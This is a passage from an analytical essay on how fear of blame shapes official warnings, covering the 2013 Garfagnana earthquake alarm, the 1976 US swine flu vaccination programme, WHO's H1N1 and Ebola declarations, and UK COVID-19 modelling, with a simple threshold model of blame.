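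The Department passed the information on, apparently in the same technical language. The document bore the signature of Franco Gabrielli, who had replaced Bertolaso as its head, according to Blitz Quotidiano. The province of Lucca then told mayors that more shocks could occur near Castelnuovo in the next few hours. A timeline in barganews' *Earthquakes* gives the sequence for the evening:

- At 9 pm the mayor of Castelnuovo received the warning.
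- At 10.19 pm he advised residents on Twitter to sleep away from home, and then decided to evacuate the historic centre.
- At 10.39 pm the mayor of nearby Barga invited people in tall or unsafe buildings to leave.

Thousands of people spent the night in cars, schools and sports halls, and staff emptied hospitals and care homes. At about 3 am the Department circulated a statement in which the institute clarified that it had not forecast strong earthquakes. None came, and people went home in the morning. The president of the province insisted that the mayors had given advice, not orders, but Blitz Quotidiano reported that municipal police in the town of Gallicano had ordered residents out by megaphone.

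Gabrielli called the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, told the BBC that scientists were now protecting themselves. If the risk was between zero and 40%, she said, they would report 40% even if they thought it was closer to zero.

The events of 31 January do not support Maffini's charge. If Gresta's account is right, the seismologists did what they had done all week. Gresta had an interest in saying so, but Gabrielli also said that the note was purely informative. If the verdict changed the seismologists' behaviour, it probably made them less willing to explain what their findings meant for the public, rather than more likely to exaggerate the danger.

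Fear of blame is more likely to have changed what the Department did. According to the BBC, the Commission, the Department and local government used to interpret and filter scientific information before it reached the public. In 2013 the Department passed a specialist document to mayors who were not equipped to judge it. An official who withheld such a document might face a manslaughter charge if an earthquake followed, and passing it on removes that danger. Gabrielli denied that anyone was trying to shift the decision to the mayors, but he had reason to deny it. He also had reason to blame a court for an alarm that had started with a document he signed.

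The mayors turned the note into advice to leave. One told Blitz Quotidiano that they "could not have done otherwise". The site suggested that facing a charge of raising a false alarm would be much easier than facing a conviction like those at L'Aquila. The 1985 case supports this, since Zamberletti kept his post. Blame for a miss had risen sharply while blame for a false alarm had stayed low, so under the threshold model mayors should have been willing to act on a much smaller risk.

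Some residents did not mind the false alarm. One mother told the BBC that her children had played with their friends until late and gone out for breakfast in their pyjamas. But a firefighters' union leaflet, USB's *Per una protezione, veramente civile* (2013), asked why nobody had reported Gabrielli for *procurato allarme* (raising a false alarm).

The 1985 alarm is also the best reason to doubt that the verdict fully explains the response in 2013, because the same valley emptied 27 years before the L'Aquila convictions, after a weaker shock than the one that opened the 2013 series. People in 2013 also remembered the destructive earthquakes in neighbouring Emilia the year before, and a message could by then reach every telephone before anybody corrected it. The deaths at L'Aquila would have frightened mayors even if no court had convicted anyone. The verdict probably made officials more cautious,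 but the Garfagnana case alone is not enough to tell by how much.

### Separating the science from the decision

A decree in October 2011 redefined the Commission's organisation and functions, and in May 2012 the government amended the 1992 law on civil protection by decree. The old law had required "prediction" to include identifying the risks of calamities. The amended law called for identifying probable scenarios and, "where possible", monitoring and alerts. Scotti thinks this wording would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction. Both changes came after the prosecution began but before the verdict, so the convictions cannot have caused them. Under the 2018 civil protection code, the Commission gives technical and scientific advice and may recommend improvements in forecasting and prevention.

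The Supreme Court divided responsibility in a similar way in 2015. Scientists had to use the best available knowledge, while the government, through the Department and local authorities, was responsible for precautions. This should protect experts who give an honest assessment that turns out badly. It also leaves more of the legal risk with officials who speak to the public, which gives them a reason to warn early. If scientists supply only findings, someone must have the job of explaining them, and the 2013 alarm is an example of what can go wrong when nobody does.

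After the L'Aquila earthquake, the Italian government asked an international commission of scientists to review earthquake forecasting. The commission found that nobody could reliably predict individual earthquakes, but recommended telling the public more about probabilities. By 2014 seismologists at the national institute had built an operational earthquake forecasting system that calculated the chance of earthquakes across Italy over the coming week, with daily updates. They sent the results to the Civil Protection Department, which remained responsible for deciding what to do.

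By Grandori and Guagenti's estimates, the forecast probability of a strong earthquake in an area like L'Aquila might rise from 0.02% to only 2% after a magnitude 4 shock, so no strong earthquake would follow 49 times out of 50. About half of strong earthquakes would come with no foreshock to raise the probability. Grandori and Guagenti also calculated the effect of adding a second, independent precursor of the same quality. If the authorities gave an alert only when both occurred, the chance of an earthquake after an alert would rise from 2% to 62.5%, but the share of strong earthquakes that came without an alert would rise from 50% to 75%. The example is hypothetical because researchers have much shorter records for most other possible precursors than for foreshocks.

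Publishing a figure of 2% would have let families in L'Aquila decide for themselves whether to sleep in the car, and it would have been much harder to present as "no danger". But a mayor with that figure still has to decide whether to close a school or empty a hospital. Di Bucci and colleagues argue that politicians should agree with their communities in advance on the acceptable level of risk, including the consequences they are prepared to live with. Otherwise, each mayor has to choose a warning threshold on the night, knowing what happened to officials who chose wrongly before.

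## Pandemic alerts from swine flu to Ebola

Italian courts punished a false reassurance, but public health agencies have more often been blamed for false alarms, first over an American vaccination programme in 1976 and then over the World Health Organization's (WHO's) response to swine flu in 2009. WHO did not declare an international emergency over Ebola in West Africa until August 2014, and several experts said the criticism of 2009 had made it timid. If they are right, blame for a false alarm delayed the declaration and led to many deaths. Some evidence supports their explanation, but there is better evidence for other causes of the delay.

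### The vaccination programme of 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught flu, and one who refused hospital treatment went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the US government's disease agency, found swine flu in four of the men, including the one who died. Scientists then believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. David Sencer, who directed the CDC, later wrote with a former colleague that blood tests suggested the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers at the base (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*).

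Sencer met the agency's vaccine advisers on 10 March, and they agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers would have to start soon to make enough vaccine for the autumn. Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, later interviewed them for a government inquiry. *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of the resulting book, reports that most of the advisers had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number at the meeting. One of them, Russell Alexander, kept asking what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of injecting it, but nobody answered him.

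Sencer's memo to his superiors described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. It recommended vaccinating all 213 million Americans within three months, at an estimated cost of $134 million. One of its arguments against doing nothing was that the administration could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". In terms of the threshold model, Sencer was telling politicians that a miss would bring them more blame than a false alarm.

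Sencer's staff expected people who could not get a shot in time to be furious if a pandemic came, and critics to accuse the CDC of raising a false alarm if none did. One staff member told Neustadt and Fineberg that there was "nothing in this for CDC except trouble". The staff supported vaccination anyway because their job was to prevent disease, so fear of blame is a poor explanation for their advice.

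President Gerald Ford announced the programme that month, and vaccination began on 1 October. More than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine by mid-December, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Only one more human case of swine flu with no direct link to pigs turned up, in Missouri. Doctors were also reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, in recently vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never restarted it on the same scale. Neustadt and Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair*, put the risk from the syndrome at about 1 case in 105,000 vaccinations and 1 death in 2 million, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

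The absence of an epidemic does not prove that the programme, which many people called a fiasco, was a bad bet. At the same death rate, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107 people. A pandemic one-tenth as deadly as that of 1918 would have killed 50,000, so even a 2% chance of one meant 1,000 deaths on average. On those figures, mass vaccination would on average have saved more people than it killed, provided the vaccine worked moderately well.

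The better criticism is that Sencer tied the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to give it to the whole country. Manufacturers had to order eggs within about two weeks, but the decision on mass vaccination could have waited longer. In *Reflections*, their closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that making the vaccine and waiting for a second outbreak would have served the country well even if one had come. Sencer's staff had rejected waiting because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travel could spread the virus faster than that. Sceptics in the states later claimed that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of the virus reappearing. Neither side could test its claim, but Alexander had raised the question in March, so this criticism does not depend on hindsight.

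### The dismissal of David Sencer

The new Carter administration replaced Sencer in February 1977, mainly because he had run the CDC for more than ten years and swine flu had damaged his effectiveness. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, had taken outside advice. His deputy told Sencer in private on 4 February. The news leaked three days later, during a televised meeting on flu vaccine that both men attended, and people assumed Califano had sacked Sencer on the spot. A leading epidemiologist told Neustadt and Fineberg that Sencer "was canned for doing his job".

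The public remembers only one of the two reasons for Sencer's firing. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote in its obituary, *David Sencer* (2011), that he was "fired when the project went awry". The remembered version probably mattered more than the accurate one to anyone who later considered raising a similar alarm.

Califano commissioned the inquiry to learn lessons for next time, not to name culprits. In their 1978 report, Neustadt and Fineberg found that flu specialists had been overconfident in theories based on very little evidence, and that officials had not planned for changing their minds. Sencer and his immediate superior, Theodore Cooper, had been proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. This left Ford stuck, because a 10% forecast in March could have fallen to 3% by August as the weeks passed without a case, but a pandemic was still "possible". Neustadt and Fineberg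 wrote that if experts will not give probabilities, officials should ask them what evidence would make them change course, and to what.

The agency's advice did become more modest. For the next flu season it proposed only that private companies make vaccine for people at high risk, as they had before 1976. When a new strain, known as Russian flu, spread in early 1978, officials proposed about 30 million doses for high-risk groups. But Russian flu closely matched a mild virus from the 1950s, so a sensible adviser would have proposed less anyway. The agency was also asking for more than before 1976, since the government had never paid for yearly flu vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg worried more about how people would receive the agency's advice, and predicted that critics would accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new.

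### The pandemic declaration of 2009

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement between countries, took their present form in 2005. They allow WHO's director-general to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of outside experts. Margaret Chan, then director-general, did so on 25 April 2009, within days of scientists identifying a new swine flu virus, H1N1, in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June she declared a pandemic because the virus was spreading in communities in more than one region of the world.

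The formal criteria for declaring a pandemic had always been about spread, not severity. Abeysinghe's *Action and Inaction* quotes Keiji Fukuda, WHO's special adviser on pandemic flu, telling reporters in early May that people were generally developing milder illness. However, a page on WHO's website had long described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO removed those words in May, weeks before the declaration. Readers of the website could hardly have known that severity was not among the formal criteria, and critics concluded that WHO had rewritten the definition to fit a mild disease.

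The timing looked worse because governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. According to Honigsbaum's *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (2017), many members of Chan's emergency committee turned out to have links with vaccine manufacturers. The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, held a hearing in January 2010. There, Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, accused WHO of raising a false alarm that benefited drug companies. Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, wrote a memorandum for the assembly calling for more transparency, and the assembly's final report blamed WHO for unjustified fear and wasted public money.

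WHO asked a committee of outside experts to review what had happened, and Harvey Fineberg, who had helped investigate the 1976 programme, chaired it. The committee's report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), found no evidence of malfeasance, but it faulted WHO for failing to clear up the confusion over the word "pandemic", for having no consistent measure of severity, and for keeping the names of the emergency committee's members secret during the crisis.

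By the formal criteria the declaration was correct, because the virus did spread around the world. But estimates of deaths in its first year run from about 150,000 to 575,000, which is within the range of ordinary seasonal flu, although more of the dead were young. People who had relied on the old web page had reason to feel misled, and WHO was partly to blame because it had used the word "pandemic" in two senses.

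### Why the Ebola declaration came late

The Ebola virus causes a severe fever and in some outbreaks has killed up to 90% of the people infected. Cheng and Satter (2015), in *Emails*, used leaked WHO documents to reconstruct the response to the West African epidemic, and Honigsbaum drew on the same documents. The main steps in 2014 were as follows:

- On 23 March WHO announced that Ebola had broken out in Guinea.
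- In mid-April a WHO scientist in Africa emailed headquarters in Geneva to ask for experienced staff, under the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT".
- On 4 June headquarters heard that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international emergency. Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for epidemic diseases, replied that it would not help and might hurt the countries involved.
- On 10 June Briand, Fukuda and others wrote to Chan that even calling a committee to discuss an emergency "could be seen as a hostile act".
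- On 30 July Joanne Liu, the president of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), urged Chan in person to declare one.
- On 8 August Chan did so. Nearly 1,000 people had died, and the final toll was more than 11,000.

Two inquiries in 2015 linked the delay to the criticism of 2009. The first was by an outside panel that WHO's governing board had requested. The *Report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* lists criticism of WHO for declaring an emergency over H1N1 among many causes, including poor data, reluctance to challenge governments, worry about the economies of the affected countries, and a hope that diplomacy would be enough. The panel did not rank the causes.

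The second inquiry, by 19 experts convened by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, was harsher. One of its members, Ashish Jha, told the Harvard Gazette (*An indictment of Ebola response*, 2015) that the delay in sounding the alarm was the "most egregious failure". The NZ Herald reported that internal memos seen by the panel showed fear at WHO of upsetting African dictators and of being criticised if the outbreak turned out to be as mild as H1N1. This is the most direct evidence that blame mattered, although the newspaper summarised the memos without quoting them. The inquiry's own account, *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015), proposed giving the decision to sound the alarm to a standing committee protected from political pressure.

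Cheng and Satter's reporting does not mention a fear of repeating 2009. The officials they quote were worried about harming economies, angering governments and interfering with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Briand said that declaring an emergency in a developing country was "sort of a death warrant". Officials may have been more willing to write down concern for Guinea's economy than for their own reputations. But the emails Cheng and Satter quote were private, and the officials had no obvious reason to expect that a journalist would read them. WHO denied that politics had delayed the decision, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*.

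Blame from a government angered by a warning differs from blame for a false alarm because it comes even if the warning is right. The threshold model can include it as an extra penalty, A, for any warning. The adviser then warns when p is above (F + A)/(F + M). With the earlier values of F = 1 and M = 9, a penalty of 3 raises the threshold from 10% to 40%, even though the blame for false alarms is unchanged. WHO faced this kind of blame in June 2014, when Guinea's government publicly criticised it for publishing figures that conflicted with the government's own.

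### Other reasons for the delay

Many experts who had nothing to fear from the H1N1 dispute also underestimated the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The roughly two dozen known Ebola outbreaks before 2014 had caused about 2,200 infections and 1,500 deaths in total. Honigsbaum argues that specialists had come to see Ebola as a neglected tropical disease that died out on its own in remote forests. David Heymann, a veteran of several outbreaks who had left WHO, told a London meeting in May 2014 that the virus was too deadly to keep spreading. Pierre Rollin, the CDC's Ebola expert, returned from Guinea the same month thinking the worst was over. A British doctor in Sierra Leone remembered WHO and MSF officials saying there was no risk of a large urban outbreak, though MSF soon warned that the epidemic was out of control.

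Case counts were incomplete because families were hiding patients from foreign medical teams they did not trust, and Guinea's health ministry was sharing only confirmed cases. Recorded cases dipped in mid-April, and by the end of May Liberia had reported no new ones since 9 April, which seemed to support the optimists.

WHO was also short of money. Its outbreak department shrank by about 20% in 2013, and *Toward a Common Secure Future* says the organisation had cut nearly two-thirds of its emergency response unit. In early June 2014 one of its scientists called WHO "overwhelmed with outbreaks", with polio and MERS, a new respiratory disease, also spreading. This helps explain why help was slow and information poor, but it explains less well why WHO delayed declaring an emergency, because a declaration costs it very little.

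Abeysinghe's explanation is that the regulations direct attention to some diseases more than others. Countries rewrote them after the SARS epidemic of 2003 and must now report every case of SARS, smallpox, polio and new types of human flu. For other diseases, they use a flow chart to judge whether the event is serious, unusual and likely to cross borders. H1N1 was a new virus that spread through the air, whereas Ebola had been known since 1976 and spread by close contact. This Ebola epidemic was unusual because local health systems were weak and it reached cities.

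The regulations allowed an earlier alarm, as Abeysinghe accepts. Reports of infections in Liberia and Sierra Leone had reached WHO by 25 March, so officials could have answered yes to every question on the chart. The director-general could also act over a government's objections. *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations* explains that if the two sides do not agree within 48 hours, the director-general may decide alone. After the epidemic, *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* proposed making a country's need for outside help a primary condition for declaring an emergency, a condition Guinea would have met from the start.

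### How much of the delay blame explains

WHO took 138 days to declare an emergency after announcing the Ebola outbreak. Misleading data and wrong beliefs about Ebola are enough to explain the first ten weeks or so of that delay. Blame over H1N1 is a more plausible cause of the last 65 days, after staff in Africa had asked for a declaration. But the CDC, which had not suffered the same attacks over H1N1, activated its emergency centre only on 9 July. WHO was therefore 30 days slower than a comparable agency, though the comparison is rough because an agency can open an emergency centre at home without offending anyone.

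Chan also declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, so the H1N1 dispute had not made WHO unwilling to declare one. Polio was an easier case because WHO had spent decades trying to eradicate it and nobody was likely to dismiss it as mild.

WHO's speed in declaring emergencies seems to depend on the disease. If it depended on blame for earlier decisions, WHO should have been slower after 2009 and quicker after 2014. During the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the emergency committee declined three times to recommend a declaration, partly because members feared that other countries would close their borders. WHO declared an emergency only in July 2019, almost a year into the outbreak, when more than 1,600 people had died. Yet it declared one over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, a month after it learned of pneumonia cases in Wuhan and a week after its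 committee had split on the question. It first called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March. WHO was quick to declare emergencies over two new respiratory viruses and slow in two Ebola outbreaks, as we would expect from Abeysinghe's account.

The criticism of 2009 probably added to officials' reluctance in June and July 2014, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the delay. Nobody knows how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved.

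Blame may also have worked indirectly. Honigsbaum argues that after the H1N1 "false alarm" WHO set up an internal system for grading emergencies to ration its attention. In March 2014 officials recommended putting Ebola at grade 2 of 3, meaning "moderate public health consequences", which allowed them to send help without alarming Guinea's trading partners. Ebola stayed at that grade until late July. Such a procedure can keep affecting decisions even when nobody using it is thinking about 2009.

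### All-or-nothing alarms

The public alarm had no such grades, since WHO could only declare an international emergency or not declare one. The Ebola panel thought this was part of the problem. When WHO finally declared an emergency, more than 40 countries restricted travel or trade beyond what it had advised. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, told Cheng and Satter that people had reacted by trying to keep West Africans out, when WHO had hoped they would send staff and money.

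An alarm that does this much damage is expensive to get wrong, so advisers hold it back. The WHO panel proposed an intermediate level that would bring in other countries earlier. The threshold model suggests what this might do. Suppose a miss and a false alarm each bring 10 units of blame, so the adviser sounds the alarm when the probability of disaster is above 50%. Now add an intermediate alert that brings 1 unit of blame if nothing happens, and 4 if disaster strikes, because the adviser gave some warning but not enough. The expected blame from each choice is:

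- 10p for saying nothing
- (1 − p) + 4p, or 1 + 3p, for the intermediate alert
- 10(1 − p) for the full alarm

The adviser now issues the intermediate alert when p is above 1/7 (about 14%) and the full alarm when p is above 9/13 (about 69%). The public gets a first warning much earlier but the full alarm later. Grade 2 may have worked like this for Ebola, by giving officials a respectable way to stop short of the full alarm. An intermediate level would help most if each grade had its own published criteria and brought money or staff.

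Amendments to the regulations, which countries adopted in June 2024 and which took effect in September 2025, added a "pandemic emergency" above the existing emergency. It requires a disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. This fixes much of the confusion of 2009, because "pandemic" now has a legal meaning that covers a disease's effects as well as its spread. It may also make the ordinary emergency sound less drastic. But there is still no formal international alert below the ordinary emergency, as the panel wanted in 2015. Africa's public health agency has meanwhile begun declaring continental emergencies, a system that *From PHEIC to PHECs* presents as a way for African countries to depend less on WHO's judgement.

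### The projection of 1.4 million cases

Soon after the late alarm over Ebola, the CDC made a prediction that proved far too high. In September 2014 it published a model projecting that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after adjusting for unreported cases. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, had fewer than 30,000 reported cases.

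The 1.4 million figure was one scenario. In another from the same publication, the epidemic would be almost over by the same date in January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that limited infection and the dead were buried safely. Newspapers mostly led with 1.4 million, although Tom Frieden, the CDC's director, said when the figures came out that he did not expect the worst of them to happen.

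The WHO panel treated it as good news that the worst-case projections had not come true, and said that control had improved once people understood the risk and sent resources. The United States had promised up to 3,000 troops and more than a dozen field hospitals. Foreign help was not the only reason for the improvement, though, because cases in Liberia were falling before most of the American clinics opened, and some of those clinics treated hardly any patients. Liberians had also changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. The projection had assumed that they would not, which was a poor assumption when people were watching their neighbours die.

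Some critics have since cited the figure as an example of the flaws of epidemic models, but nobody at the CDC lost their job over it. The agency had published the hopeful scenario alongside the frightening one, and thousands of people had already died, so few could say that the danger was imaginary. People were also already blaming WHO for the epidemic because it had warned too late.

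## COVID-19 models and the scenarios that did not happen

British modellers came under much heavier attack over COVID-19 than the CDC had over Ebola. Critics nicknamed Neil Ferguson, who led the modelling team at Imperial College London, "Professor Lockdown". Much of the criticism concerned three sets of figures. One was a forecast of 100,000 cases a day after England reopened in July 2021. The other two were not forecasts: about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, and the deaths in the Omicron scenarios of December 2021.

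### From assumptions to outcomes

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, adapted a computer simulation from earlier work on pandemic flu. It places artificial people in households, schools and workplaces that resemble the real ones, and they infect one another there or through chance contacts in the community. The results depend on four groups of assumptions:

- Spread. Each infected person would infect 2.4 others on average when nobody was immune (a number called R0), with about six and a half days between one infection and the next.
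- Immunity. People who recovered could not catch the virus again in the short term, so it would eventually run out of people to infect. In the simulation, this happened after 81% of the population had caught it.
- Severity. About 0.9% of infected people would die, from 0.002% of children under ten to 9.3% of people over 80.
- Behaviour. Each policy would change how often people met. For household quarantine, the team assumed that half of households would comply, and that their contacts in the community would fall by 75% while their contacts at home doubled.

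Great Britain has about 65 million people. If 81% of them catch the virus and 0.9% of those die, about 470,000 people die. The full simulation, which works through the same steps in much more detail, gave 510,000 deaths. The table shows how the total changed with the response. Most of the ranges come from varying R0 between 2.0 and 2.6 and, for the last three rows, the number of intensive care cases that would trigger social distancing.

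| Assumed response | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| None | 410,000–550,000 |
| Home isolation of cases, household quarantine, and distancing for over-70s, for three to four months | about 250,000 |
| Home isolation, household quarantine, and distancing for everyone | 44,000–120,000 |
| Home isolation, distancing for everyone, and school and university closures | 6,400–71,000 |
| All of the measures in the two rows above | 5,600–48,000 |

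R0 has a large effect on the speed of an epidemic. Ignoring immunity, 1,000 infections would lead to about 1 million new ones in the tenth round of transmission if R0 is 2.0, and 14 million if it is 2.6. But R0 has much less effect on total deaths in an unchecked epidemic, because most people catch the virus either way. The death rate matters more. The team thought it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.4%, and scaling the 510,000 deaths to those rates gives about 230,000 to 790,000.

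### Reasonable worst cases

Governments also ask modellers for a "reasonable worst case", a planning scenario based on pessimistic but plausible assumptions. If modellers choose the assumptions well, events should usually turn out better than the scenario. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023), written for the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, describes two cases in which they did not.

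The planning scenario of late March 2020 was too low for the peak of the first wave, though it was higher than total deaths by September. In July 2020 the Cabinet Office asked SPI-M-O, the modelling subgroup of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), for another scenario to cover the following winter. In Imperial's model, more than 64,000 people could die in hospital between September and March if the epidemic was still growing from December onwards. The UK recorded 85,000 COVID-19 deaths in that period. The two figures are not quite comparable because the second includes deaths outside hospital, and the more dangerous Alpha variant accounts for part of the gap, but it would be unfair to call this worst case alarmist.

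Worst-case scenarios cause trouble when people mistake them for forecasts. In October 2020 SPI-M-O asked four groups for "reasonably bad" winter scenarios. Somebody leaked a slide of the results to the BBC on 31 October, the day the government announced England's second lockdown. The slide labelled the scenarios as forecasts. They were more than two weeks old and did not account for the local restrictions introduced since. Many news outlets concentrated on the most pessimistic of the four, according to *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an official review for future chief medical officers and scientific advisers. Ferguson thought the lockdown was right but was uncomfortable that these scenarios had apparently influenced the decision, given that more recent projections also supported it.

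### The 510,000 deaths of March 2020

Ferguson and colleagues called it "unlikely" that there would be no controls or spontaneous changes in behaviour. In July 2020 Ferguson told the New Statesman (2020) that the figure of 500,000 deaths was "never really going to happen". Even so, *Report 9* introduced its figure of 510,000 deaths with the words "we would predict", which made it easy to read as a forecast.

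People did change their behaviour, and the government imposed a lockdown on 23 March, a week after the report, so nobody can directly check Imperial's projected death total. A second model, in evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), gave 570,000 deaths for England alone, with a range of 150,000 to 1.2 million. The agreement suggests that Imperial had not made a large arithmetic error. It is weaker evidence that the inputs were right, since all the modellers had to work from the same scarce early data.

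The more testable parts of the report were too optimistic. Its assumptions imply that infections would double about every five days, but by 23 March Ferguson thought they were doubling about every four. The UK had recorded about 127,000 deaths by the end of March 2021, more in one year than any suppression scenario projected for two. Those scenarios assumed that the government would bring back social distancing whenever intensive care cases passed a set number, and keep it in place 55–96% of the time. Ministers did not do this in the autumn of 2020, and the more transmissible Alpha variant then spread. The suppression scenarios' assumptions did not hold, as with the do-nothing scenario, but this time deaths were higher than projected.

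The critics' best argument is that 500,000 deaths would never have happened, because frightened people would have stayed at home anyway, so comparing that figure with the actual toll exaggerates what the lockdown achieved. Sweden's experience supports this point. It relied mainly on recommendations, and Ferguson accepts that Swedes reduced their contacts almost as much as people in many other European countries. He replies that Swedish measures took longer to control the epidemic than those in Britain and Denmark. He adds that Britons would have had to cut their contacts by a similar amount with or without a law, and that nobody will ever know whether they would have done so voluntarily.

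The 510,000 figure may also have influenced the decision less than its fame suggests. According to Ferguson, SAGE moved towards tougher measures on 16 March because milder ones would have overwhelmed hospitals, which the government now considered unacceptable, and because intensive care data suggested that the epidemic was further advanced than people had thought. The report estimated that even the best of the milder policies would require eight times as many intensive care beds as were available. That estimate is a better target than the 510,000 figure for critics who want to show that modelling misled the government.

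### The 100,000 cases a day of July 2021

England planned to lift almost all its remaining restrictions on 19 July 2021. SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), dated 7 July, said the size of the next wave in hospital admissions was highly uncertain and depended on how quickly people returned to their old habits. It did not forecast case numbers. The University of Warwick's *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity* (2021), one of the studies behind it, modelled seven patterns of behaviour. Daily admissions peaked at 668 (range 530–951) in the most cautious and 2,490 (1,270–4,760) in the least cautious.

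Small differences in the assumptions had large effects because most older people were now vaccinated. SPI-M-O pointed out that a vaccine that is 94% effective against hospital admission results in three times as many admissions among vaccinated people as one that is 98% effective (6% against 2%), and the data could not distinguish the two.

On 18 July Ferguson was much more definite, telling the BBC's *Covid* that it was "almost certain" that the country would reach 100,000 cases and 1,000 hospital admissions a day, and that cases might reach 200,000. The Spectator Australia lists other failed predictions from that month, including one by Susan Hopkins of Public Health England, who said on 11 July that the peak was three doublings away unless something changed. Cases were already near their peak of about 60,000 a day. They fell for two weeks and then stayed at around 25,000 from the start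 of August.

Ferguson's statement was a forecast, and it was wrong. It came from medium-term projections, which extend the current trend for a few weeks and had suggested that cases would pass 100,000 within a week or two. But SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections* (2021), published on 21 July, warned that the projections "are not forecasts or predictions" and that it was hard to predict when an epidemic would peak. In this case, one of the modellers turned a projection into a forecast.

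Ferguson's confidence was hard to justify even on SPI-M-O's own figures. On 7 July, SPI-M-O had estimated that the epidemic was growing by 3–7% a day. At that rate, cases would take another 10 to 23 days to double from 50,000, so Ferguson had to be almost certain that growth would continue that long while schools closed for the summer. If "almost certain" means 95%, his Brier score is 0.95², or about 0.90, while a forecaster who had said 50% would have scored 0.25 (lower is better).

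The modellers probably went wrong by assuming that people would keep behaving as they had in early July. Later analyses suggested that the Euros football tournament had temporarily increased social contact. The NHS app was also telling very large numbers of people to isolate. Ferguson says that modellers still have no definitive explanation, and that no group predicted the long plateau that followed.

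Ferguson said afterwards that he was happy to be "wrong in the right direction". In *Have I been unfair to Neil Ferguson*, Sayers (2021) objected that overly pessimistic forecasts also do harm by causing anxiety and affecting government policy. Sayers contrasted the mild mockery of Ferguson with the treatment of Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist whose early speculation had been too optimistic. She faced what Sayers called a campaign of public humiliation, including attempts to obtain her private emails.

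In the threshold model, advisers who suffer more for optimism than for pessimism will warn too readily. Sayers identified a real incentive, but two scientists are not enough to show that modellers responded to it. Ferguson had also suffered more than mockery by then. He reports that many members of SAGE and SPI-M-O received extensive abuse, as did the scientists in the *Nature* and *Science* surveys.

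### The Omicron scenarios of December 2021

Scientists identified Omicron as a dangerous new variant on 26 November 2021. Ferguson's team emailed a large set of scenarios to the government's chief advisers on 6 December. The scenarios varied in how quickly infections doubled, from every 1.5 days to every 3.5 days, and in how far the variant could evade immunity. Most of the scenarios that fitted the observed growth led to at least 28,000 extra deaths by June 2022.

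All the scenarios assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, the variant it was replacing. The reports called severity a key uncertainty, and Ferguson's email explained that readers could scale the deaths up or down once they knew more. Ferguson's team published its first estimate on 23 December, two days after a South African one, and found that Omicron cases were about 40% less likely than Delta cases to need hospital care. With more data, the team put the risk of death 69% lower. Reducing 28,000 deaths by that percentage gives about 8,700. England went no further than "Plan B", the modest restrictions the government had announced on 8 December, and deaths stayed far below those of the previous winter.

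The scenarios failed because their assumption about severity was wrong. Critics have a strong case here, because the scenarios varied other things but held the most important unknown fixed, so they looked like a range of possible futures when they were not. There were early signs from South Africa that Omicron was milder. *Chapter 5* replies that nobody could tell whether the same would be true in Britain, which had a different population and a different history of infection and vaccination. That was a good reason to show results for both levels of severity rather than rely on the milder one. An official could do the scaling from Ferguson's email, but a newspaper reader who saw only a graph could not.

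Ferguson considers Plan B proportionate because ministers had to decide two weeks before reliable evidence on severity existed. This is a reasonable defence of the decision, since waiting would have been dangerous if Omicron had been as deadly as Delta, but it does not explain why the scenarios left out a milder variant.

### Modelling what officials asked for

In *A consensus of evidence* (2022), Graham Medley, who chaired SPI-M-O, offers part of an explanation. He says that the group's statements addressed questions from policymakers and issues that members thought might matter to policy. Officials also supplied some of the assumptions, such as the speed of the vaccine rollout. The request for the July 2020 worst case specified how infections would develop up to the end of November.

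If officials choose both the question and some of the assumptions, critics can say that officials largely choose the answer, and that a government that asks only about bad outcomes won't hear about better ones. Medley notes that other critics accused the modellers of using the models to promote their own preferred policies. He calls the two accusations mutually exclusive and says neither is accurate. But both could be true, since officials could have influenced some assumptions and modellers others.

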